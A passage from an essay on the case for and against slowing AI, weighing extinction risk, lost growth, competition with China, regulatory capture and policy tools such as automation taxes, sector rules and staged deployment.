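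Bostrom counts only the people alive today. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

Slower economic growth would leave people who survive with or without a delay poorer. If AI raised yearly growth from 2% to 5%, a one-year delay would leave output about 3% lower in every later year. Governments could have spent part of that lost output on displaced workers, though British workers gained almost nothing from economic growth between 1800 and 1830.

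### Rivals, incumbents and wasted time

Leading AI developers increasingly agree that they may need to slow down soon, but none can do so alone without falling behind its rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it unless China slowed down too, which is why Amodei also wants talks with China and continued export controls. Slowing down could make a catastrophe more likely if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

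The objection that other countries would pull ahead in AI is strong against slowing capabilities in one country, but weaker against slowing deployment there. If a government told its insurers to automate more gradually, that would not give other countries more powerful AI. The insurers might lose business to foreign competitors, but many services, such as hospitals and benefit offices, face little foreign competition.

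Another objection is that limits would protect companies already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September, he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

AI companies have a reasonable case for not slowing down. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together. But Anthropic has shown that a company can at least take small steps by itself.

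The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than a bill already before Congress and says it reads like a victory for the company's business interests over its stated concerns.

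Amodei's November plan is less obviously self-serving. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers until they caught up. A waiting period also does the most harm to a company whose new model is far better than its old one. The capability thresholds are a greater worry, because whoever decides what counts as safe enough could keep a rival's model off the market. That risk is a good reason to agree with Karpf that the leading companies should not set the pace themselves.

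Society may also waste the time it gains by slowing AI. British towns took about 30 years to act on advice to build sewers, and the American retraining programme for workers hurt by trade helped nobody for its first seven years. Governments often respond only to harm they can see, so they may take longer to act if a slower transition does less visible damage each year. Some adjustment happens without government action, as older workers retire and new entrants replace them, but no similar process makes AI safer.

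### Choosing what to slow

| Tool | What it slows | Who gains time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits, including waiting periods | Progress in the best systems | Safety researchers | Employers can keep replacing workers with existing models |
| Staged deployment | The spread of a new use | People looking for harms | Slow harms take longer to appear than a typical trial lasts |
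| Sector rules | Use in chosen industries | Regulators and the public | They follow the danger of mistakes, not the danger to jobs |
| Automation taxes | Replacement of workers by machines | Workers in affected jobs | AI that replaces one worker may help another |
| Notice periods | One employer's layoffs | Workers about to lose their jobs | They do nothing for people whom employers never hire |

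The evidence on social harm is mostly about people who lost jobs or services. These losses occur when an employer or a government changes what it does, which may be years after the invention that made the change possible. The evidence is therefore relevant to measures that slow deployment, but it gives little direct support to limits on AI capabilities.

Capability limits could still help workers indirectly by delaying AI's ability to do some jobs. A clerk who retrained as a bookkeeper or paralegal, for example, might have several years in the new job. A single pause would give workers little of this extra time if AI kept improving afterwards. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes instead of one big step, in which case people would need time to adjust to each change.

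Automation taxes have the most economic modelling behind them. Lehr and Restrepo favour a temporary tax over slowing invention, but they studied machines that clearly replaced people. The same AI subscription may replace a junior programmer and make a senior one more productive, and taxing it would discourage both uses. None of the studies of deaths after job loss tested such a tax, so anyone who believes it would save lives must assume that it would keep enough people in work or protect their pay.

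Sector rules have some support from the American prescription forms, which slowed the spread of OxyContin and prevented many overdoses. The forms are a good precedent for keeping a dangerous product out of places where it would do the most damage, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Sector rules are less suited to protecting jobs, because they would slow AI most in hospitals and courts, while most of the Americans who are highly exposed to AI and least able to adapt do clerical and administrative work.

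Notice periods have few drawbacks, because the employer can still automate. Since 1989, American law has required most large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. Sixty days may let a family cut its spending and start looking for work, but it is far shorter than the five years over which workers prepare in Lehr and Restrepo's model. It would also have done little about the loss of pay in Pennsylvania, which lasted more than a decade.

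Staged deployment has little direct evidence behind it, but it could produce the evidence that the other tools lack. Researchers could randomly assign public agencies to adopt AI quickly or slowly, then record what happens to staff and claimants and test whether people notice that they are losing influence. A few years would be enough to detect wrong decisions, job losses and hospital admissions, but effects on deaths would take longer. The results might also miss the people most affected so far unless researchers followed the young applicants whom the agencies would otherwise have hired.
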